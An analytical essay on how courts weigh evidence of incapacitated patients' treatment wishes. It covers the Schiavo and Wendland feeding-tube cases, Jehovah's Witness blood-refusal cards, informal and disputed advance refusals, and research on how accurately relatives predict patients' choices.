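The Schindlers argued that testimony this contradictory could not be clear and convincing. Altenbernd replied that the standard "permits a decision in the face of inconsistent or conflicting evidence". The rule is generally sound, because a judge with good reason to believe one witness and not another may end up quite certain. Garibaldi had applied it to the doctors in *Jobes*. But the rule makes the trial judge's opinion of the witnesses very important, and Altenbernd did not explain why Greer had believed some of them over others.

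The law professor O. Carter Snead (2017) describes the case as essentially a factual dispute about what Schiavo wanted. Snead argues that Florida's courts claimed to apply the clear and convincing standard, which they took from the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Guardianship of Browning* (1990), but abandoned it. A federal appeals court had held in 2005 that they did apply it in Schiavo's case. Altenbernd's opinion recites the standard and adds that doubtful cases must be decided in favour of life, but it includes too little of the testimony for a reader to judge whether the evidence met the standard.

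Altenbernd also framed the decision in a way that made a refusal more likely. He asked what Schiavo would choose after ten years in a vegetative state with no hope of a cure, rather than after a few weeks in a coma. Beverly Tyler, who studied American attitudes to life support, had testified at trial that most people, including those who favour treatment at first, would not want it to continue indefinitely without a reasonable prospect of a cure. Altenbernd doubted that such surveys were relevant, but was satisfied that the trial judge, Greer, had not relied on them too heavily.

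In 2005 the Schindlers disputed the meaning of their daughter's words. Baptist Press reported their argument that Florida's legal definition of a "life-prolonging procedure" did not include providing sustenance at the time she allegedly spoke. This is a weak guide to what she meant, because people talking about machines and tubes at home are unlikely to have a statutory definition in mind. Greer refused further delays and set 18 March 2005 for the removal of the tube. Schiavo died on 31 March.

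### A husband who would inherit

In the early 1990s Michael Schiavo won a large malpractice award for his wife's care. He would inherit what was left if she died while they were married, but the money would presumably go to her parents if he divorced her first. Each side suspected the other's account of her wishes was motivated by money. Greer discounted this concern, and Altenbernd found no evidence that either side was seeking financial gain.

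The Schindlers wanted a guardian ad litem because of Michael's possible inheritance. Altenbernd thought an inheritance should not automatically require one, because a patient usually depends on someone close to her if she has no living will, and such people tend to be her heirs. A court that disqualified every heir would lose most of the witnesses who knew the patient well.

Michael had asked the court to decide in his place, so Greer acted as surrogate after both sides had presented their evidence. Altenbernd thought a guardian ad litem would duplicate the judge's work and might bring in hearsay or material outside the record. This arrangement addresses Rehnquist's worry in *Cruzan* about one-sided hearings, since the Schindlers had every reason to challenge Michael's witnesses. But it leaves nobody to look for witnesses whom neither side wants to call, which Brennan wanted a guardian ad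 litem to do.

Under this arrangement, Greer still had to decide how far to believe Michael, given his interest in the outcome. It would help to know when a witness first mentioned the patient's remark and whether anyone without a stake also remembers it. A husband who told his wife's doctors about the remark before any money was at stake is easier to believe than one who first mentioned it years later. Altenbernd's opinion does not discuss when Michael first reported what his wife had said.

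Rehnquist pointed out in *Cruzan* that even devoted relatives are not entirely disinterested, and their feelings can be hard to separate from the patient's own wishes. In *Jobes*, Garibaldi accepted that a surrogate could consider how the patient would have felt about the effect of treatment on her family. A husband may therefore testify truthfully that his wife would not have wanted to burden him, while also wanting to be free of the burden himself.

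### Robert Wendland

Wendland rolled his truck at high speed in September 1993 while driving drunk. He was in a coma for several months and began responding to people about a year or more after the accident. Werdegar (2001), in *Conservatorship of Wendland*, wrote that at his best in 1995, Wendland could throw and catch a ball, draw circles, pick out a block of a requested colour and steer an electric wheelchair with help. He could not speak, swallow safely or communicate reliably, and one side of his body was severely paralysed. Doctors did not expect his mind to improve further.

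Wendland's wife, Rose, authorised three operations to replace dislodged feeding tubes and refused a fourth. Their daughters, his brother Michael and all twenty members of the hospital's ethics committee agreed with her. The committee had not spoken to Wendland's mother, Florence, or his sister Rebekah Vinson, who went to court to block Rose's decision. Rose became his conservator (California's term for an adult's court-appointed guardian) and asked for authority to end the feeding. The lawyer the court appointed for Wendland supported her.

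The evidence of his wishes came from two conversations. When Rose was deciding whether to turn off her dying father's respirator, Wendland told her, "I would never want to live like that." On cross-examination she agreed that he had been talking about living like a vegetable or in a coma. Later, after a drinking incident, his brother warned him that he would have a terrible accident. Three relatives remembered his answer:

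- Rose recalled him saying, "Just let me go. Leave me alone."
- Michael remembered warning him that he would end up in hospital "like a vegetable". According to Michael, he replied, "Don't let them do that to me."
- His daughter Katie recalled that he would not want to live if he could not provide for his family, enjoy the outdoors, feed himself, talk or communicate.

Michael's version describes being unconscious, but Wendland was conscious by the time Rose refused the fourth operation. Katie's version closely matches her father's life after the accident. They could all be telling the truth about different parts of one conversation, but if only Michael's version is accurate, Wendland never said anything about being awake and disabled.

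In April 1997 his doctor also questioned Wendland directly, using a board marked "yes" and "no". Wendland indicated that he was in pain, wanted people to leave him alone and did not want more therapy. When the doctor asked whether he wanted to die, he gave no answer. The doctor believed that Wendland had understood some of the questions but had no way to check which ones, so the answers are poor evidence for either side.

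The trial judge found no clear and convincing evidence that Wendland, who was neither vegetative nor terminally ill, would want to die in his circumstances. The judge also found that his wife, Rose, had not proved that ending the feeding was in his best interests. Sims opened the intermediate appeals court's opinion, *Conservatorship of the Person of Robert Wendland*, with "This is the hardest case." That court would have limited the judge to checking that Rose had considered her husband's interests in good faith. California's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in August 2001. Wendland had died while the justices were considering the case, but they decided it because the question was likely to come up again.

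### Why California limited its rule

A California statute required conservators to follow a patient's wishes if known and otherwise to act in the patient's best interests. The commission that drafted it expected the ordinary civil standard of proof to apply. Werdegar accepted that standard for most medical decisions but demanded clear and convincing evidence when a conservator wanted to withhold life-sustaining treatment from a conscious patient.

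The rule covers conservators because they get their authority from a judge rather than the patient. A patient who appoints an agent presumably picks someone she trusts deeply, and the agent's power to refuse treatment comes from her choice. A conservator may be a relative, a stranger or a public official, so a court can't presume that he knows what the patient wanted. This reasoning fits Rose Wendland poorly, since she was Robert's wife and the trial judge found that she had acted in good faith. The rule still applied to her because a judge, rather than her husband, had chosen her for the role.

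Werdegar treated conscious patients differently because they might feel hunger and thirst as they died. If Rose was wrong about her husband's wishes, he could have experienced an unwanted death from dehydration. Werdegar admitted that a conscious patient might also feel the treatment as an unwanted intrusion and its end as a relief. Like Rehnquist, she gave more weight to the irreversible mistake. ElderLawAnswers' *Conservator May Not Withdraw Life Support From Conscious Conservatee* quotes her as writing that the ruling affected "only a narrow class of persons".

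She found no American decision letting a guardian stop feeding a conscious patient. In a 1995 Michigan case, Michael Martin had made his wife promise not to let him live "like a vegetable" or "on machines". The court required a serious, considered decision about the same or very similar circumstances, and Martin was conscious. Wisconsin used the lower, ordinary civil standard of proof but required a "clear statement" of the patient's wishes. Patients rarely make such statements, so the lower standard does not help families much.

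| | Jobes | Peter | Schiavo | Wendland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks | Would not want to live like Quinlan or on a respirator | No life support or heroic measures | A few oral statements against artificial life support | Would not want to live like a vegetable; in one version, or unable to talk or feed himself |
| Witnesses | Husband, cousin and two friends | Johanning and nine other accounts | Husband and his brother, among others; testimony conflicted | Wife, brother and daughter |
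| Condition | Vegetative | Vegetative | Vegetative | Conscious, severely disabled |
| Standard for wishes | Clear and convincing, or else the family's judgment | Clear and convincing | Clear and convincing | Clear and convincing |
| Finding on wishes | Trustworthy but not clear | Clear | Clear | Not clear |
| Who decided | Husband and parents | Johanning, subject to the ombudsman's review | Trial judge | Trial judge, on the wife's request |
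| Outcome | Feeding could stop | Ombudsman had to reconsider Johanning's request | Feeding could stop | Feeding had to continue |

### What explains the differences

Jobes's remarks were probably at least as strong as Schiavo's as evidence of her wishes. Both women were young and healthy when they spoke, and Jobes had returned to the subject repeatedly over eight years. The rulings differed partly because the appeal judges treated the trial judges' findings differently. In Schiavo, Altenbernd asked whether Greer had enough evidence and upheld his finding. In Jobes, Garibaldi deferred to the trial judge on the medical evidence but replaced his finding about Jobes's wishes. That finding might well have survived under Altenbernd's approach.

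Garibaldi's approach is defensible because an appeal court can judge from a transcript what a witness's words prove, and her opinion depended on that rather than on whether Jobes's friends were lying. Schiavo's witnesses contradicted each other, so a judge who had watched them testify knew more than one who had only read the record. Credibility therefore partly explains the ruling in *Schiavo* but very little of the one in *Jobes*.

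The outcomes match whether the patient was conscious better than they match the strength of the patient's remarks. No court kept any of the three vegetative patients on a feeding tube for lack of proof, but Wendland, who was conscious, had to stay on his. In his separate opinion in *Matter of Jobes*, Handler wrote that facts about a patient's condition often "gloss over or shore up" decisions that judges present as the patient's own. But consciousness can't explain every outcome. Nancy Cruzan was also vegetative, and her parents lost at first because Missouri, unlike New Jersey, did not let a family decide without clear proof.

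It is also hard to tell whether the rulings differ because some patients were conscious or because the remarks fit some patients' conditions better than others. People's remarks usually mention vegetables, comas and machines, so they fit an unconscious patient much better than a confused or disabled one. Katie Wendland's testimony is the exception. If a judge believed all of it and still kept her father on the feeding tube, the more likely reason would be that he was conscious.

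The choice of decision-maker could change a case even if the evidence stayed the same. If Wendland had signed a form naming Rose as his agent, the strict rule for conservators would not have applied to her. If the Schiavos had lived in New Jersey, Michael and the Schindlers would all have counted as close family. Garibaldi's rule in *Jobes* works when relatives agree, as Jobes's did, but it does not say whose judgment prevails when they disagree. She sent such disputes to court but insisted that judges would only enforce the guidelines, not make the decision.

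### A family's knowledge as evidence

The best argument for relying on families is that they know much more about a patient than the remarks they can quote. Garibaldi quoted a legal writer, Newman, who argued that relatives know a patient's goals, moral views and attitude to sickness, even if she never mentioned life support. Newman thought that putting this knowledge into words required "a literary skill beyond the capacity of many, perhaps most, families". A wife who has lived with a man for twenty years has seen him be ill, visit hospitals and depend on other people, but in court she can only repeat two or three things he said, which the judge then finds too general.

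Many weak signs can also add up. Suppose a family has noticed five things about a patient, each one and a half times as likely in someone who would refuse a feeding tube as in someone who would accept it. If the five are independent, together they favour refusal by about 7.6 to 1, which raises a 50 per cent chance of refusal to about 88 per cent. A court that examines each remark separately and dismisses it as casual will miss their combined weight. Family knowledge can also help when the patient never imagined the condition they are now in, which was the main difficulty for Mary O'Connor's daughters.

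The public seems to give families' knowledge some weight, but less than it gives the patient's own words. Garibaldi cited a 1986 poll of 800 New Jersey residents about patients in a hopeless coma. In it, 84 per cent would let the family stop treatment if the patient had said she did not want machines to keep her alive, and 64 per cent would if she had said nothing but the family believed she would refuse.

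The best argument against relying on families is that nobody can check an intuition. A lawyer can ask when a remark was made, who else heard it and what prompted it. If a husband testifies that he simply knows what his wife would want, there is little to ask him, and he will sound just as sure if he is wrong. He may be describing what he would want himself. Handler quoted the legal scholar Martha Minow, who called substituted judgment "fraught with guesswork" and suggested that at its best it may express sympathy for the patient without discovering her wishes. The five signs are also weaker evidence if relatives have discussed them for years at the bedside, because their memories are no longer independent.

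*Schiavo* and *Wendland* strengthen this objection because they show that close relatives can be sincere and confident and still contradict each other. Terri Schiavo's husband and parents all knew her closely but reached opposite conclusions about her wishes. Wendland's wife and mother disagreed too. Such disputes are far more common in court than among families generally, so the two cases don't show how often relatives are wrong. Later researchers measured this by comparing relatives' predictions with patients' own answers.

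Much of the objection concerns relatives who give only their conclusion. Katie Wendland listed things her father could not bear to lose, so the judge could ask whether Robert had valued the outdoors and his independence that much, and whether his mother remembered him the same way. Schreiber had wanted similar details about how Claire Conroy reacted to her sisters' deaths. Under the *Jobes* rule, relatives who agree need not give any such account, but a family that shares a mistaken idea of the patient will agree as readily as one that knew her well.

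## Blood-refusal cards and a note on a phone: how far writing carries

Robert Wendland's relatives remembered three versions of one answer, and no one could check what he had said. If he had written it down, they would have agreed on his words, though they might still have argued about what he meant.

A written statement can be better evidence than a remembered one. The text stays the same while witnesses' memories drift. A date shows how old the wish is and what the person had been through by then. Writing takes some trouble, which suggests she thought about what she wanted. Schreiber preferred considered positions in writing, and Wachtler added that people who have written down a wish are more likely to announce a change of mind. A signature connects the words to her without relying on a relative who may care about the outcome.

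Each of these advantages can fail. People sign text that someone else composed, forget to date it, or sign to get rid of a visitor, and signatures can be forged. Several cases that show these weaknesses concern Jehovah's Witnesses who had signed refusals of blood. A refusal of blood is about the easiest medical wish to put in writing, because it names one treatment that everybody has heard of and applies whatever the illness. A judge does not have to wonder, as Mary O'Connor's judges did, whether the patient's words cover the proposed treatment.

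### Two unconscious patients with cards

In *Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990), Robins described how Georgette Malette, 57, arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Kirkland Lake in June 1979, unconscious and bleeding heavily. A truck had hit her car head-on and killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse, printed in French and signed, but not dated or witnessed. On it Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, asked that nobody give her blood "under any circumstances", and said she fully realised the implications.

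The emergency doctor, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave Malette blood when her condition worsened. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and told him to stop, but he refused. Malette recovered and sued him. The trial judge thought the transfusions might well have saved her life and found no negligence, but he awarded her $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent.

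Shulman had several doubts about the card. Malette might have left her faith or signed under pressure from her family. She might not have known the risks, or might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. His lawyer added that she might not have known the card was still in her purse. No evidence supported any of these possibilities. Robins held that doctors should take clear instructions as the patient's wishes unless they have evidence to the contrary. If Shulman had found such evidence, he could have treated her as he would any other emergency patient.

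Robins based this on the reason the law lets doctors treat unconscious people without consent in an emergency, which is that it assumes a reasonable patient would agree. A doctor who knows that the patient has refused can no longer assume that. Robins also took the fact that Malette carried the card as a sign that she still meant it. That inference is reasonable but not very strong, since people also carry cards they have forgotten about. The daughter's account supported it, although Robins treated her account as confirming Malette's wishes and did not base the decision on the daughter's instructions.

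The best evidence that the card was accurate came later, when Malette woke up and sued. Courts in these cases can almost never ask the patient, but here her answer matched the card. Shulman could not have known that at the time, and one accurate card does not show how often such cards are right.

Pennsylvania's courts had reached the opposite result in the case of Darrell Dorone, a 22-year-old Jehovah's Witness whom a car accident left unconscious in July 1984. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Estate of Dorone, In re* (1987), a helicopter took him from a New Jersey hospital to one in Pennsylvania, and his belongings stayed behind. His parents agreed to an urgent brain operation but refused blood. With Dorone on the operating table, the hospital telephoned a judge, who heard from the surgeon and the hospital's administrator. The parents did not testify; the surgeon reported their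 refusal. The judge made the administrator temporary guardian so that he could consent to blood. Two days later Dorone needed another operation, for a blood clot, and the hospital asked for a second telephone hearing.

Dorone had also apparently signed a card refusing blood, though Spaeth (1985), writing for the intermediate appeals court in *In Re Estate of Dorone*, said only that he had "purportedly signed" it. The state's highest court held, according to DiSomma's summary in *In re Estate of Darrell Dorone*, that only "a fully conscious contemporaneous decision by the patient" can outweigh medical necessity in an emergency that needs an immediate decision. Its ruling did not rest on the signature. The judges doubted that anyone could tell what Dorone wanted at that moment, and they regarded other people's accounts of his wishes as speculation. They therefore upheld the orders even though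 the hearing judge had not heard from Dorone's parents, his fiancée or his minister.

These doubts apply to every card, because an unconscious patient cannot make a contemporaneous decision. Even a card signed that morning in front of two doctors would fail under this rule. Shulman's lawyer proposed nearly the same test in Ontario. Robins rejected it because Malette had signed her card for exactly the situation in which no doctor could advise her.

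Robins has the better argument about what a card is for. The Pennsylvania rule does respond to a real difficulty, since a judge on the telephone has little time to find out whether a card is genuine or current. But the judge in Dorone's case could have used that time to hear from Dorone's parents, who were evidently within reach because they had just consented to his operation. In a later English case, a judge held a telephone hearing about blood from 11.45 at night until 3.25 in the morning, and heard two doctors, two of the patient's daughters and a lawyer appointed to represent her.

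Pennsylvania later gave written refusals more weight. Unlike Dorone, Maria Duran, another Jehovah's Witness, had used a durable power of attorney to appoint a health-care agent to speak for her. In *In re Maria Isabel Duran* (2001), an appeals court held that state law protected her "unequivocal refusal" of blood and that a trial judge should not have appointed an emergency guardian to override it.

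### A refusal that outlived its reason

Robins would have let a doctor give blood despite a card if there was real evidence against it, but nobody had any against Malette's. Munby, an English judge, had such evidence to weigh in *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003). The patient, known as AE, was a young woman who urgently needed blood and could not speak for herself. While she was a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed what barristers at 39 Essex Chambers (2012) describe as a standard form, worded as an absolute and irrevocable refusal.

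AE came from a Muslim family and had become a Witness as a child, after her mother joined. Her father told the court that she had since become engaged to a Muslim man, had promised to return to Islam and had stopped going to Witness meetings. She had done all this while she still had capacity, but she had never withdrawn the form.

Munby divided the burden of proof. An adult is presumed to have capacity, so anyone who claims that a patient lacked it when she signed must prove it. People who want doctors to follow a refusal must prove that it exists, is still valid and covers the treatment. Munby required clear and convincing proof of this, and if doubt remained, doctors should preserve life. He also put a practical burden on anyone who claims that an undisputed refusal has lapsed to point to some sign of this, such as the patient's words, her actions or a change in her circumstances.

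The practical burden stops relatives from defeating a refusal with guesses like Shulman's. AE's father met it with evidence of what she had done. The people relying on the form then had to show that her refusal was still valid, and they could not. AE had refused blood because of her faith, and Munby concluded that the refusal could not remain valid once she had decided to leave that faith. He did not need to find that she had thought about the form when she got engaged.

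The form also had a clause keeping it in force until she revoked it in writing. Munby held that the clause had no effect, because a person with capacity must be free to change her mind in any way she likes. Wachtler had expected people who put their wishes in writing to announce a change of mind, but AE changed her religion and did nothing about the form. She may have forgotten it, or assumed that it no longer applied once she had left her old faith.

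Her conduct is strong evidence because it removed the only reason she had for refusing. But a refusal can have more than one reason. An 80-year-old woman, whom the court called Mrs W, had signed a similar document in 2001. In *Re PW*, Poole (2021) quotes it as giving two reasons, her religious convictions and her wish to avoid the hazards of transfusion. If Mrs W had left the faith, the second reason would still have been in the document. But that reason was part of the printed form, so it is uncertain whether she ever held it.

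### Conduct that is harder to read

Mrs W had stayed in the faith. She had attended meetings, more recently by video, until shortly before doctors found a bleeding tumour in her stomach in September 2021. By then she had Alzheimer's disease and lacked capacity. She could have bled to death at any moment without a transfusion, but she might have lived another five to ten years if she had one and further treatment.

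England now had a statute, the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under it, a refusal stops being valid if the person has "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. There were several candidates:

- In 2020 she had given her four children a lasting power of attorney, a document appointing them to decide about her health and welfare. She left no instructions about blood and never told them about the 2001 refusal.
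- Earlier in 2021 she had made hospital staff remove a "do not resuscitate" notice that they had put in her records by mistake. According to her daughter, she did not mention blood.
- In hospital she told one doctor that she would accept a transfusion if it would save her life, provided the blood was "clean". Half an hour later she told the same doctor that she would rather die, and that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

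Poole ruled that the refusal was no longer valid and that she should have the blood. He read "done" to include words, and he held that a person's behaviour can count even after she loses capacity. But he said the inconsistency has to be clear and judges should not strain to find it.

This is much weaker evidence than AE's engagement and conversion. Wanting resuscitation is compatible with refusing blood, and Robins had stressed that Malette's refusal did not mean she wished to die. Mrs W's power of attorney is ambiguous too. She chose not to let her children decide about life-sustaining treatment, but she may have done so because she wanted doctors to decide or because she thought the earlier form already covered it. Her answers in hospital contradicted each other. The doctor thought the second set formulaic and the first more genuine, but his notes from the day record nearly the opposite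 impression.

People sign advance refusals to control what happens after they lose capacity, and Mrs W's refusal would have protected her little if a confused answer could cancel it. But ignoring a frightened patient who asks for blood seems cruel, and Poole (2025), in *Re AB*, thought it would be troubling to disregard such a wish entirely. One reasonable compromise is to give more weight to what an incapacitated person says repeatedly. Mrs W's answers were poor evidence for either side by that measure.

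The age of her document is a better reason for doubt. Suppose that 2 per cent of people who sign a refusal change their minds each year without telling anyone. The figure is invented, but it shows how a signature loses force:

| Age of the refusal | Signers who still mean it |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% |
| 5 years | 90% |
| 20 years | 67% |

If a mistaken death is three times as bad as mistaken treatment, the evidence has to make refusal at least 75 per cent likely, as in the calculation for Nancy Cruzan. On these assumptions, a year-old form easily meets that threshold, but a twenty-year-old form does not without other evidence. If the person re-signs the form or shows it to a doctor, its age would be counted from that date. The code of practice under the English act advises people to review their refusals regularly, although it does not treat old ones as automatically invalid. Malette's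 card had no date, so the only sign that it was still current was that she carried it. Mrs W's refusal was apparently on a register, where it would have stayed even if she had forgotten it.

### Duane Horton's last note

Handwriting, a signature and witnesses traditionally tie a document to a person, but a note typed on a phone may have none of them. Michigan's Court of Appeals considered such a note in *Estate of Horton* (2018). Duane Horton, who died by suicide at 21, left an undated, handwritten journal entry in which he said his farewell was in Evernote, a note-taking app on his phone, and gave the details needed to open it.

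The note contained apologies, wishes for his funeral and a paragraph about his property. He wanted his trust fund to go to his half-sister, not his mother. He had typed his full name at the end. His mother, who would have inherited everything if he had died without a will, argued that the note was not a will.

Michigan ordinarily requires a will to be in writing and signed, with two witnesses. It also accepts a will without witnesses if the person has dated and signed it and written the important parts by hand. Horton's note satisfied neither rule. But another section of the state's probate code allows a court to treat a document as a will anyway if whoever relies on it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the dead person intended it to be his will. The probate judge found that Horton did, and the Court of Appeals agreed.

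The journal served much of the purpose of a signature. It was in his handwriting and directed readers to a specific note, which he had described as his farewell. The note showed that he expected to be dead when people read it, and in it he said who should get what. The judges could also consider evidence from outside the document, including his poor relationship with his mother.

The ruling shows how circumstances can authenticate an informal text, but it is only an analogy for living patients. The Michigan section concerns wills and gives no one authority over medical treatment. The judges also had to decide only whether Horton, when he wrote the note, meant it to dispose of his property. A patient's note has to be applied to an illness she may not have foreseen, perhaps years later, and she may have changed her mind since. Horton wrote his note shortly before he died, so he had almost no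 time to change his. A mistake about a will gives money to the wrong relative but does not make the dead man suffer, whereas a patient may still feel hunger, fear or relief, and can sometimes show what she wants now.

A formal document can be less reliably linked to its supposed author than Horton's note was. Poole considered a living will that a 43-year-old man, AB, had apparently signed in front of two witnesses in April 2024, a month before he suffered severe brain damage. His doctors did not see it until late August, when his fiancée produced it during a bitter quarrel with his family. She later relied on it to keep them away from him. The family thought that it was forged or that somebody had pressed him to sign it. They said that the style was not his and that the documents produced with it got his pet name for his grandmother wrong.

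Both witnesses stated that they had helped AB with the wording and watched him sign. Poole thought the family's suspicions still deserved a hearing, but he refused to admit a handwriting expert for the fiancée or a linguistics expert for the family because he did not think he needed either to decide the facts. According to Kitzinger (2025), the family later dropped the allegations, so no court ruled on them. AB could have prevented much of this by giving his doctor a copy, which would have independently established that the text existed before his injury. A date typed on the document cannot establish that. The same problem affects any stored text that someone with a stake in the outcome can edit, including logs of conversations with software.

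### What makes a writing strong evidence

The form of the document decided none of the four main cases. Malette's card had no date or witness but still bound the doctor. Horton's typed note succeeded, although AE's signed form failed. Dorone would have lost with any document. Formalities help mainly as evidence that the person chose the words and meant them, and other evidence can also show this.

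However, a statute can make a refusal's binding force depend on its form. The English act requires a refusal of life-sustaining treatment to be in writing, state that it applies even if life is at risk, and be signed by the patient and a witness. Neither Malette's card, which had no witness, nor a phone note like Horton's would be binding under these rules. Kitzinger cites two cases in which judges declined to treat an unwitnessed refusal as binding, but such a document still counts as evidence of what the person wanted. Judges have excused smaller mistakes, including one in which the date of signing was entered as the refusal's expiry date.

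Content matters more, because a genuine and recent document proves nothing about a situation it does not cover. Malette's request covered every circumstance in which a doctor might give her blood. AB's living will was harder to apply because someone had to predict his recovery first. He refused artificial feeding after a "bad brain injury" only if he was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. Poole read another clause as adding a second condition, that AB was also unlikely to regain the ability to decide for himself. Doctors could not know on the first night whether either condition was met. At one hospital, staff wrongly recorded that he had regained consciousness, so they thought the refusal did not apply.

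Even if a document covers the situation, it may no longer have reflected the person's wishes when she lost capacity. Robins in Ontario started by trusting the card and Munby in England started by requiring proof, but they treated this problem in much the same way. Both ignored bare speculation that the patient had changed her mind, and both would let doctors treat once there was real evidence that she had. They might differay over a document with no evidence either way about whether it still reflected her wishes, such as an old form she had never mentioned to anyone. Robins's approach favours following it. Munby's is less clear, because the practical burden would fall on those who wanted to set it aside, but he resolved any remaining doubt in favour of life.

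Deliberation is harder to judge from a document than any of this. A patient may tick a row of boxes in a waiting room and sign in front of a receptionist. Her form names the treatments, carries that day's date and has a witness, and nothing she does afterwards contradicts it. Yet the form may show little more than that she wanted to finish the paperwork. In Malette's case, the judges did not ask whether a doctor had explained the risks to her, partly because a well-known religious belief explained her choice. No such belief explains the ticked boxes, so a court would need to know what the patient understood and why she chose as she did.

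A signature also cannot show that the person had capacity. In *NHS Trust v T* (2004), a woman had signed a refusal of transfusions although she had accepted them in earlier emergencies. The High Court found that she had lacked capacity to make the refusal, because she believed her own blood was evil.

### A form signed to end a conversation

Courts in England and Wales now have to deal with such forms. Kitzinger, who observed the hearings, describes the case of a 90-year-old woman with dementia in Wales. In August 2023 the woman had signed a form refusing any treatment that would require her to go into hospital, even if her life was at risk. A nurse from a charity that specialises in advance care planning had visited her at home and drafted it. The wording sounds personal: "I am 88 years of age and I will take my chances."

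Her daughter gave a very different account of how the form came about. She said that neither she nor her mother had asked the nurse to come, and that her mother was agitated throughout the 90-minute visit. The nurse filled in the form, but her mother would not let the nurse read it back and signed to make her leave. The neighbour who signed as a witness had not been in the room. When the daughter asked afterwards what should happen if her mother had a stroke, her mother told her to do what she liked. In November 2025 the judge, Keller, ruled that the refusal was invalid and that doctors must not rely on it.

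The form had looked reasonably strong. It was less than two years old when the woman entered hospital again in March 2025, it was specific about hospitals, and it included the required statement about risk to life. Its main weakness was how she had come to sign it, which no doctor could have discovered by reading it. If the daughter was right about the witness, the form also did not meet the statutory requirements, whatever her mother had wanted.

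But the daughter's evidence was not entirely consistent. She said her mother had not understood the document, but also that her mother believed she had cancer, had seen relatives die of it, and wanted the document so that she would not go through the same thing. The second account describes someone with a reason for refusing. The daughter did not attend the final hearing, nobody there challenged the case against the form, and the charity's records did not help either side. The judge therefore relied mostly on one relative's memory to decide how much weight to give a document that was supposed to reduce reliance on such memories.

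Kitzinger thinks the judge was entitled to find the refusal invalid, and on this evidence that seems right. By her account, he also accepted that the form should not count even as an indication of the woman's wishes. This is harder to justify, because a person may sign a form too hastily for it to bind her doctors and still mean part of it. When the woman did go into hospital in 2025, she ate little, declined most of her medication and refused to work with the therapists. She was found to have capacity to decide where to live and went home. Her conduct fits the dislike of hospitals recorded on the form, though it doesn't prove that she would rather have died than be admitted.

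## Relatives and living wills tested against patients' own answers

A judge who believes a daughter's account or follows a signed form rarely learns whether the patient would have agreed. Researchers can get closer to an answer because they can ask people who still have capacity. In the usual study, a patient reads about illnesses she doesn't have and says which treatments she would accept for each. The person who would probably decide for her, most often a spouse or an adult child, separately predicts her answers, and the researchers count how many match.

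In *Substituted judgment*, an early study of this kind, chronically ill elderly patients said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. The researchers compared their answers with the views of close relatives and doctors. Patients in another study imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, on a breathing machine, with little prospect of waking after several months, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their hearts stopped.

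### What a match shows

A patient's answer given while she has capacity is only a stand-in for what she would want while incapacitated. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the best test would compare a surrogate's decision with what the patient wants while she is incapacitated, which nobody can find out. Asking patients after they recover doesn't fully solve the problem, because a patient may then give a different answer from the one she would have given before she fell ill, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They suggest questioning people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, again after they regain it.

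*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares these studies to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers have focused so much on accuracy that they have missed how surrogates really make decisions. That criticism is fair if the aim is to understand how families decide. But a court that asks a husband what his wife would have chosen is also asking him to guess her answer, so it needs to know how often husbands guess correctly.

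Some answers will match by luck. If a patient refuses treatment with probability a, and a relative with no insight into her wishes predicts refusal with probability b, they will agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The table shows what kappa would be if 68 per cent of predictions matched, which is roughly the rate relatives achieve. In these examples, the refusal rates are invented and relatives predict refusal as often as patients choose it.

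| Patients who would refuse | Agreement by chance | Correct if one always predicts refusal | Kappa when 68% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0 |

So 68 per cent could reflect a fair amount of knowledge or none at all, depending on how much patients differ from one another.

### How often relatives are right

The figure comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review that the same three authors had published a year earlier. It covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned treatment that the patient needed to stay alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

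Surrogates' accuracy depended on the scenario. Shalowitz and colleagues later selected scenarios for which opinion polls gave some idea of what the public wanted. Many of these concerned the patient's current health, or things most people have heard of, such as comas and CPR. Surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time on these scenarios, so they must have done worse than 68 per cent on the rest. A crude rule based on the polls scored 78.5 per cent without any information about the individual patient. The harder scenarios are probably closer to the disputed court cases. Mary O'Connor and Robert Wendland were awake and badly impaired, a condition people seldom discuss in advance.

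Surrogates chosen by patients did not predict their answers measurably better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and pairs who had discussed treatment did not do measurably better than pairs who had not. This weakens one reason Werdegar gave in *Wendland* for trusting an appointed agent over a conservator, that a court can presume the agent knows what the patient wants. It does not affect her other reason, because an agent's authority comes from the patient's choice whether or not the agent can predict the patient's answers.

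More recently, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar gap in a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners also took part. Respondents predicted their partner's answers to three questions about treatment and got 1.9 right on average. Nearly 95 per cent of participants would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and were unlikely to regain it. In their current health, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation, and 59 per cent would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. A stranger who knew these results and gave the majority answer every time would get about 2.2 right, so decades of living together gave the partners no visible advantage. The comparison slightly disadvantages the partners, because they could say they had no idea and scored nothing when they did.

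The survey also covered eleven broader wishes about the last months of life. Respondents made the fewest mistakes about pain, with 7.5 per cent misjudging whether their partner thought it important to live without pain. By comparison, 42 per cent misjudged whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner. These results fit Schreiber's decision in *Conroy* to rely on pain when a patient's own views are unproved. Claire Conroy wished to die in her own house, a kind of preference that partners often misjudged.

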